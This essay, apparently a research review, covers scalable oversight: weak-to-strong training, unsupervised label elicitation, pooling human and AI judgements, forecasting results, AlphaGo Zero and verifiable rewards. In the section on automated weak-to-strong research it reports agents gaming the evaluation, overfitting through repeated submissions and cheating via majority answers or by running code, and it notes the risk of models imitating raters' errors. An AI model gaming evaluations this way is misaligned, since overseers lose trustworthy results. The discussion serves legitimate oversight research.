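The theorem assumes that the student finds the best fit to the teacher's labels, that the functions it can learn include every blend of any two of them, and that they also include the truth. Without the last assumption, disagreement would be poor evidence of improvement, because a student could disagree with its teacher simply by being worse. Charikar and colleagues also prove a weaker version for students that can only get close to the truth. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, where the answer is a category instead of a number.

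Later work suggests that a good teacher and a good student are both needed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error from the teacher's quality and warns against training the student for too long on weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that even an informative teacher can't make up for earlier training that didn't give the student the right structure for the task. This would be expected if weak labels only draw out abilities the student already has.

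### Improving the labels, or doing without them

Improving the teacher is one way to get more out of weak-to-strong training. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers over three turns. Four 7-billion-parameter models learn to answer the questions using these arguments, and their averaged predictions become the labels for training the larger model.

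| Dataset | Teacher without debate | Student, plain training | Student, debate-assisted labels | Ceiling | Gap recovered, plain | Gap recovered, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
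| AnthropicHH (preferred responses) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Debate recovered a large share of a small gap, adding between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points of accuracy over plain training. On AnthropicHH, a 0.70 recovery means almost nothing, because even the ceiling was about what guessing between two equally common answers would achieve. Debate did do better than having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer, which was mostly no better than plain training. The teachers also learned from correct answers, which people may not have for the tasks where they most need help.

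Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together. It tries to maximise this score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It then adds the logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives each of four hidden labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.77. The constant α sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions.

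Labelling every example "true" would also be highly predictable, so the method penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "response A is better than B" and "response B is better than A" as true. The search starts from about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, especially early on, which helps it escape a poor starting point. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

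Models trained on ICM's labels did almost as well as models trained on correct labels. They scored 77% against 78% at checking solutions to maths problems, and 91% against 92% at recognising false answers to questions that many people get wrong. At choosing the more helpful and harmless chatbot response, ICM scored 68%, while a model trained on one person's label per example scored 65.5%. The correct answer on that task was whatever most of four people had chosen, so ICM agreed with pooled human judgement more often than the model trained on individual labels did.

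The researchers also had the model guess which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which it was much better than people. Five people averaged 60%, and ICM reached 80%, about the same as training on correct labels.

Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, then used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with the company's human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. A company reward model graded the results, so the test did not directly measure whether users would have liked the assistant.

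ICM looks for a consistent set of labels, so it can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. When the researchers made a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. People therefore still have to say what they want, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that people would also need to check that the model has understood them.

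The method also depends on people indirectly, through the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods like ICM work because they favour labels to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, and that this makes the whole process partly supervised. The model learned what truth and helpfulness look like from a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. ICM replaces the human labels but still draws on the pooled human judgement in that text.

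### Could AI systems find better methods?

By 2026, Anthropic was using AI systems to search for weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

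Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The AI agents recovered 0.97 after working for five days, a total of 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different starting idea. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few similar approaches.

One method, which recovered 0.93, shows that a teacher may need to contribute little. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that consistently divides the responses into two groups. The pattern doesn't reveal which group is better, so the method chooses the option that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It then gives little weight to examples on which the pattern and the teacher disagree. The teacher's labels mainly serve to identify the better group, and most of the rest comes from the student.

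Results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of the best methods, which the researchers could retune for each task but not otherwise change. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code, where the human result was about half as high. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code, where the student's unaided judgements were much weaker.

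A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Anthropic describes the method used in the trial as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a different method had recovered 0.78. The method in the trial estimates where the teacher is unreliable and falls back on the student's own leanings there. On Anthropic's data, those leanings were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the model's knowledge well enough, because they tried only one simple way of prompting it to choose.

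The 0.97 should also be treated with some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. They never saw the correct labels, but the score depended on those labels, so they could use repeated submissions to select methods that suited the test. Some also cheated. On maths, one agent ignored the teacher altogether after noticing that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right. On code, one ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. The best method also worked on maths, which suggests that its result wasn't just luck, but people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have such a score to guide their search.

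### Do people make mistakes like weak models?

All the weak-to-strong experiments use small models in place of people, and this may make the problem look easier than it is. Suppose a teacher is right 80% of the time. A student that always answers correctly agrees with 80% of the teacher's labels, while one that predicts the teacher's errors as well can match all of them. With enough labels, training favours predicting the teacher.

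Large models seem to find the mistakes of small models hard to predict. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. People's mistakes may be much easier to predict, because most of a language model's training consists of predicting what people write. A superhuman model might then learn to give the answer its raters would give instead of its own better one. When Burns and colleagues tested teachers with several artificial kinds of error, students improved less if the errors were easier to imitate, although rewarding the student's confidence could still help.

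That remedy helps only if the student is right when it trusts itself over its teacher. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) finds that training can fail when the student is confidently wrong in the teacher's blind spots, where the teacher's labels are least able to correct it. The paper compares four ways of training on harmlessness data and suggests that variation in the student's predictions could warn of such failures early.

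The experiments may also make elicitation look easy because the models had probably met similar questions, with answers, in their training text. People can't have written down examples of abilities that no person has. To address this, Burns and colleagues took an image model that had learned from pictures without labels and trained it on labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. The model still did substantially better than AlexNet. The gap-closing effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers, though people are good at recognising objects in photographs.

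Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately their students predicted preferences. They didn't train another system against those predictions, so it isn't clear how robust the students would be to over-optimisation.

For tasks beyond human ability, nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered, because measuring both the student's accuracy and its ceiling requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's errors without labels as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, developers who see a model disagree with the weak human labels it was trained on would struggle to tell whether it had surpassed its teachers or was making its own mistakes.

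## Does pooling more people's judgements help a system that already outperforms them?

When one person can no longer tell whether a system is right, an obvious next step is to ask more people. Crowds are often more accurate than their members, so a system that outperforms every individual could still learn from their pooled judgement. How much it could learn depends on how accurate the crowd is and how often people and the system make the same mistakes.

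### Why crowds work, and when they don't

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gets a yes-or-no question right if the voters are independent and equally accurate. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable if each of them is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
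|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Pooling may make judgements less accurate on tasks beyond human ability. If most people would miss the error in a proof, one person will probably miss it, and the majority of a hundred people almost certainly will. A crowd with a good overall record can still be reliably wrong about questions on which most people share a misconception.

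Similar arithmetic applies to people who estimate a number. Suppose each person's error has variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The error variance of the average of n people is then:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If people's errors are independent, the correlation between them, r, is 0, and the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If r is 0.3 and one person's error has variance s², averaging ten people reduces the variance to 0.37s² and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.31s², but it never falls below 0.3s². At that correlation, a crowd of any size reduces the variance no more than about 3.3 independent people would. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias.

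A crowd's makeup can matter more than its size. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) showed that a crowd gains most over its members when their errors are negatively correlated, so that one person tends to guess too high when another guesses too low. A less skilled person who errs differently can therefore be a better addition than a more skilled one who errs like everyone else. The paper also found that a weighted average almost always beats picking the best member, unless people can be certain who that is. A clearly superhuman system comes close to this exception, because everyone knows it is the best member.

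### How much weight should the crowd get?

Even a system that is known to be better can sometimes gain from a crowd. Suppose both estimate the same number and neither is biased. The system's error has standard deviation a, the crowd's has standard deviation h, and the two errors have correlation r. The most accurate weighted average gives the crowd this weight:

w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

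The system's weight is the remaining 1 − w. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The crowd's weight is therefore positive only if a² is greater than rah, or equivalently, if r is less than a/h.

If the crowd's typical error is twice the system's (a = 1 and h = 2), the threshold is 0.5. When the errors are independent, the crowd gets a weight of 0.2 and reduces the error variance by 20%. When r is 0.5, the crowd's best weight is zero, so it adds nothing.

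Above the threshold, the crowd's estimate helps only if it is given a negative weight. At r = 0.8, the best weight is minus one third. If the system estimates 100 and the crowd estimates 106, the best combined estimate is 98, because the crowd has probably overshot and the system has probably overshot a little with it. This weighting reduces the error variance by 20%, but only if whoever combines the estimates knows the correlation.

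As the system improves and the crowd stays the same, the threshold falls. The table keeps the crowd's error at h = 2.

| System's error (a) | Crowd gets a positive weight if r is below | Best weight if errors are independent | Best weight if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% | −1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | −2% |

Recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't help if their errors are too strongly correlated with the system's. Suppose the system's error has standard deviation a, and each person's error has standard deviation s and correlation c with the system's. A larger crowd has a smaller error, but a larger fraction of that error is shared with the system. These effects cancel, so the condition for giving the crowd positive weight is c < a/s, however many people it contains.

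If the condition holds, more people increase the gain. Suppose a system has a = 1 and people have s = 2, and each person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with other people's and 0.2 with the system's. One person reduces the system's error variance by 9%, ten reduce it by 21%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 26%. If each person's correlation with the system were 0.5 instead, the best weight for their pooled judgement would be zero, however many people were pooled.

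Using the formula requires knowing how accurate the system and the crowd are and how often they err together, which nobody can measure without ground truth. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied the related problem of a person who wants to use an AI system's prediction without knowing how closely it tracks the truth. If she knew, she could benefit from any information in it that she didn't already have. Otherwise, she can still find a rule that is certain to help if her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated and she can assume some minimum relationship between the prediction and the truth. If their errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is informative enough, and her own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh that correlation.

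These calculations apply to questions with a right answer. When people vote on what they want, there may be no right answer to measure their errors against.

### Do people and AI systems make the same mistakes?

A language model learns mostly from what people write, so it may pick up the misconceptions of the crowd meant to correct it. People and models that read the same news can also be misled by the same report. And people increasingly consult AI systems before giving an opinion, which makes their answers less independent. All three effects would raise r, while improvements in the system lower the threshold.

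Byun and Wilder measured the overlap between human and AI errors using 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and predictions for 43 social science experiments. On ForecastBench, the errors of people and the AI model had a correlation of 0.96. The average squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model. At those error levels, human forecasts deserve positive weight only if the correlation is below roughly 0.94, so these forecasts deserved no positive weight. However, always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives an average squared error of only 0.25. Because both people and the model did much worse than that, the correlation may reflect something other than ordinary forecasting mistakes.

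Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The crowd may still help, because surprises add to both a and h, which brings the threshold closer to 1.

On the social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and the people were more accurate than the model. The model's predictions reduced the error of the recalibrated human predictions by about 3%. Byun and Wilder then tried prompting the model in various ways to think differently from people. When they asked it to be contrarian, the correlation fell to −0.34 and the reduction in error doubled to about 6%. This happened in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

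People and AI systems seem to reach some of their forecasts differently. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. People often rely on judgement instead of doing research that would take them a week. The agents can do that research, but they sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. These differences should keep some errors independent, although the author notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information.

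### Does the human forecast still help?

Forecasting is a good test of whether a crowd can help because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

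Human crowds helped in early comparisons. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve language models 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human participants. The median of the models' forecasts scored 0.20 and the median of the human forecasts scored 0.19. This is weak evidence that the two crowds were equally good, because 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference.

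In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median after each model had made its own forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median worked slightly better than the models' own revisions, giving scores of 0.13 and 0.14. Philip Tetlock, one of the study's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that the members of the human crowd were educated and reasonably numerate but not elite forecasters.

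In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. However, the institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its method of extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, made the same objection more forcefully.

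Competition results also support this. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This was a quick reversal, since *AI forecasting in 2026* records that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten its bots in each of the four quarters up to mid-2025, by the widest margin in the last quarter.

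None of these results shows whether adding people's forecasts to those of the best systems would improve them. ForecastBench comes closer to testing this because it gives forecasters a market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. The price combines many traders' judgements, and a forecaster can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared scores on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

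| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024), with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The market price improved the baseline models' scores by more than 16 points, but they would have done better still by copying it, so they apparently gave too much weight to their own judgement. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. After Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did each pass a separate test, which was reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand.

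Cassi's score suggests its system could improve on the market price, but Dominus had no matching run without the price, so it's unclear how much the traders' judgement contributed. The 2026 entries may also rely on prices to different degrees. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, which is consistent with copying them and making small adjustments.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information that traders miss. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a company whose AI system finished fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its system disagreed with a prediction market. That is one portfolio over a few months, and companies whose bets fail have less reason to publicise them.

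Adding people's judgements may not help a system that is much better than they are. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human and AI predictions of how much money 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers collected the predictions before the fundraising ended, so no model could have seen the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while the correlations for human evaluators ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Neither crowds nor teams combining people and AI beat the best model. But the researchers could identify that model only after seeing the results, and with only 30 projects, some of its lead may have been luck. Someone who had to choose a model beforehand might still have preferred an average of predictions.

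Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that superforecasters working with AI are the best option. Good Judgment has a business interest in this claim, but it could still be true wherever superforecasters' errors differ enough from the AI's. One such area may be conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to the author thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, though new results were months away.

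### When a human crowd overtakes the system

A system can outperform nearly every individual and still do worse than their pooled judgement. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with people on a test of choosing which of four words describes a person's mental state from a photograph of the area around their eyes. GPT-4o averaged 90% and the 17,680 people averaged 71%. GPT-4o was also slightly ahead near the top of each range.

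The researchers then formed crowds of 5 to 90 people and took the most common answer to each question. They did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o. They also formed mixed crowds with ten people for every run of GPT-4o. Their statistical model gave these estimates of accuracy, which are not directly comparable with the raw averages above:

| Test | Human crowds | GPT-4o crowds | Mixed crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
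| Original test | 99.8% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| Newer test with more racially diverse faces | 96.0% | 92.4% | 97.1% |

Larger human crowds were much more accurate at reading faces than smaller ones, but pooling more runs of GPT-4o barely improved its accuracy. People who misread a face often choose different wrong words, whereas GPT-4o tends to repeat the same mistakes. A hundred runs of a model can therefore be little better than one, however accurate the model is.

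Human crowds may also have had an advantage because a photograph doesn't record what the person felt, so agreeing with the official answer could partly mean sharing the impressions of the people who wrote the test. GPT-4o was also already an older model by 2026. A more accurate one would need less help from the crowd, as long as it didn't make many of the same mistakes.

### Asking people separately or giving them advice

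Most organisations that combine people and AI show a person the AI's recommendation and let them make the final decision. People given such advice often do better than people working alone. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), AI assistants improved human forecasts by 24–28%, and even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped.

It is harder for a human and an AI together to beat whichever of them is better alone. Byun and Wilder cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, as finding that studies typically fail to show such an improvement. One reason may be that people can't tell when to follow the AI. A person who could always tell would do better than either alone, but would also need much less help.

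In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this problem. A person and an AI system answer separately, and if they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure using over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether defendants would be rearrested.

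On all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. Its advantage came from how it handled disagreements.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person with AI advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

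People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answers, which helped when the AI was wrong but did more harm than good overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. In the cases where the first person had correctly rejected the AI's answer, the second person was right only 47% of the time and otherwise repeated the AI's mistake. Some cases were evidently misleading for both people and AI systems.

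This procedure did not always beat the AI alone. If the three judgements are independent, it amounts to a majority vote between two people and one AI system. When each person is right 70% of the time, the vote beats the AI only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. When each person is right 80% of the time, that limit rises to about 94%.

A larger crowd could overrule a better system, but it would need a larger majority. If the system is right 99% of the time and each person is right 70% of the time, five people who independently reach the same answer against the system are still more likely to be wrong than right, while six are more likely to be right. If people make the same mistakes as one another or as the system, it takes more than six, and possibly no number would be enough.

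The second person also costs money, and between 22% and 49% of cases needed one, depending on the dataset. The procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons on judging whether hotel reviews were fake, a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. Judging independently protects people from the AI's influence, but it doesn't make their judgements accurate when they are guessing.

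### Crowds of AI models

If people add too little, developers could instead pool the judgements of several AI models, but the models would need to differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best combinations on 113 questions in a Metaculus tournament used models that were both accurate and different from each other.

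*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) gives a practical example of subtracting a known error. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold, without letting them search the internet. He then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to combine their answers. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, a plain average of the models' answers had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. The learned combination scored 0.241.

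The combination gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the final forecast. The size of a model's weight correlated more with how independent its errors were (0.48) than with how accurate it was (−0.08). A formula using only the difference between two models' forecasts did nearly as well, scoring 0.243. The learned combination beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, but it improved the average score by doing much better on a minority of them. It needed 160 questions with known answers to learn the weights.

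Discussion can help too, if the models are different. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in groups of three and had them exchange short messages until they agreed. The groups estimated the number of discs in a jar, reviewed research papers, looked for sabotage in the records of an AI agent's work and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, combining the groups' conclusions was more accurate than averaging the models' separate answers. In the jar task, seeing one another's estimates helped less than discussing them. Discussion did not help groups made up of copies of one model.

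Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so a crowd of them may have fewer independent viewpoints than its size suggests. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found such overlaps among AI judges. Douven's models were far less accurate than Manifold's traders, even when he compared each model with the market price at the time its training data ended. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. By the formula above, the human crowd in that setting would have deserved most of the weight unless its errors were strongly correlated with the models'.

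## Can a system learn from results instead of from people?

For some tasks, developers can test an answer instead of asking people to judge it. A Go program wins or loses, and code returns the right output or doesn't. Training on such results avoids rewarding an answer just because judges approve of it, and nobody has to understand why a good answer works.

### Learning Go from wins and losses

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It had learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games and started by playing random moves against itself.

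In each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program then looks ahead by simulating 1,600 continuations, which usually leads it to better moves than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, it applies the rules to find the winner. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, plus a small penalty for large weights:

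loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result for the player to move (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The first term is 0.64 if the network predicted 0.2 and the player won. The second term compares the network's probability for each move, p, with the probability after searching ahead, π, and shrinks as p gets closer to π. A better network makes the next search stronger, so each round of games gives the network better examples to learn from.

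After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The table gives the programs' Elo ratings, and its last row shows a larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

| Program | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human experts' moves, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human experts' moves, then self-play | 3,739 |
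| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and learning method, but started from human games and relied on some hand-designed features. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

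Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on amateur games to predict human moves. It matched professionals' choices in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and 51.3% for the version trained for 40. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Grading the two by their agreement with professionals would therefore have favoured the weaker player.

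Starting from human games did not keep DeepMind's earlier programs at human level, although DeepMind (2017) described its later method as no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. AlphaGo Master learned first from human examples and then from the results of its own games, and it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

AlphaGo Zero also depended on people for the rules, including a precise definition of winning. Human players can agree who owns territory before they finish marking it out. A program that stops at an arbitrary point can't rely on such agreement, so the researchers chose a scoring system that gives a definite result for any final position.

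### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI systems to learn from results outside games too. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. If experts underrate a good strategy, the system gets no reward for finding it, so Silver and Sutton think relying on prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on the system's performance.

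Their alternative is a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the environment after the system acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from measurements of tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. A chef who predicts from the recipe that the cake will taste good is prejudging it.

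To illustrate the limits of learning from people, Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained 5,000 years ago on the best human reasoning of the time. It might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and experiments could have corrected that error, but more reasoning of the same kind wouldn't have. Their modern example of learning from results is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with an automatic proof checker.

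The claim that systems trained on human data can't go beyond existing human knowledge is too strong. In weak-to-strong experiments, student models regularly outperform the weaker models that teach them, and a human rater can sometimes recognise a better strategy that she would never have thought of. The argument for learning from results is strongest where experts are confidently wrong, as they would have been if they had graded AlphaGo Zero on how professional its moves looked.

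### Training on a maths problem and a program

A verifiable reward is a training reward from an automatic check, such as a known answer, a unit test or a proof checker. Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at maths and gives it this problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? The answer is 47. One common way of training works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, each ending in a final answer.
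2. A program compares each final answer with 47 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two solutions match.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The two correct solutions get 0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those with positive values and less likely to write solutions like those with negative ones.
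5. The developer repeats this with many other problems.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. It might learn to subtract the six numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 only because solutions without this step end in the wrong answer, 53. But if all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so difficult problems can take a lot of computing power.

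The need for an answer key also limits this method to problems that somebody has already solved, unless answers are easy to check directly. For example, a program can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if nobody knew the factors before.

For a coding task, the developer replaces the answer key with tests. For a function that finds the median of a list, one test might check that it returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. The model writes several versions, a computer runs each one in isolation, and the versions that pass all the tests get a reward of 1. The rest of the training is the same. No one needs to read the code, and a version that passes using an unfamiliar method gets the same reward as a conventional one.

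### Checking proofs by machine

Proofs are harder to reward because the whole argument has to be right. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao described this as an obstacle to training on long proofs: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*).

A proof checker can grade mathematical proofs in place of people. Lean, the most prominent one in recent AI work, is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a theorem and its proof. The computer checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Someone relying on the proof should still confirm that it adds no new axioms and doesn't use the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step. If the proof passes these checks, the theorem as written in Lean is proved, regardless of the proof's length or who or what produced it.

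On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The proof checker Lean checked finished work instead of supplying a training reward, so the release is a good test of whether machine checking can replace human review.

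Learning from results has so far replaced only part of human judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean proof. OpenAI's previous release was much smaller but better checked. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model had formalised every argument in Lean.

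The unformalised papers need the kind of review that Lean was supposed to make unnecessary. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company warns that some unformalised results could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious.

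Selecting which results to publish makes the unformalised ones riskier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published what it judged significant enough. With thousands of attempts to choose from, a few wrong proofs may be convincing enough to get through, though they wouldn't pass Lean.

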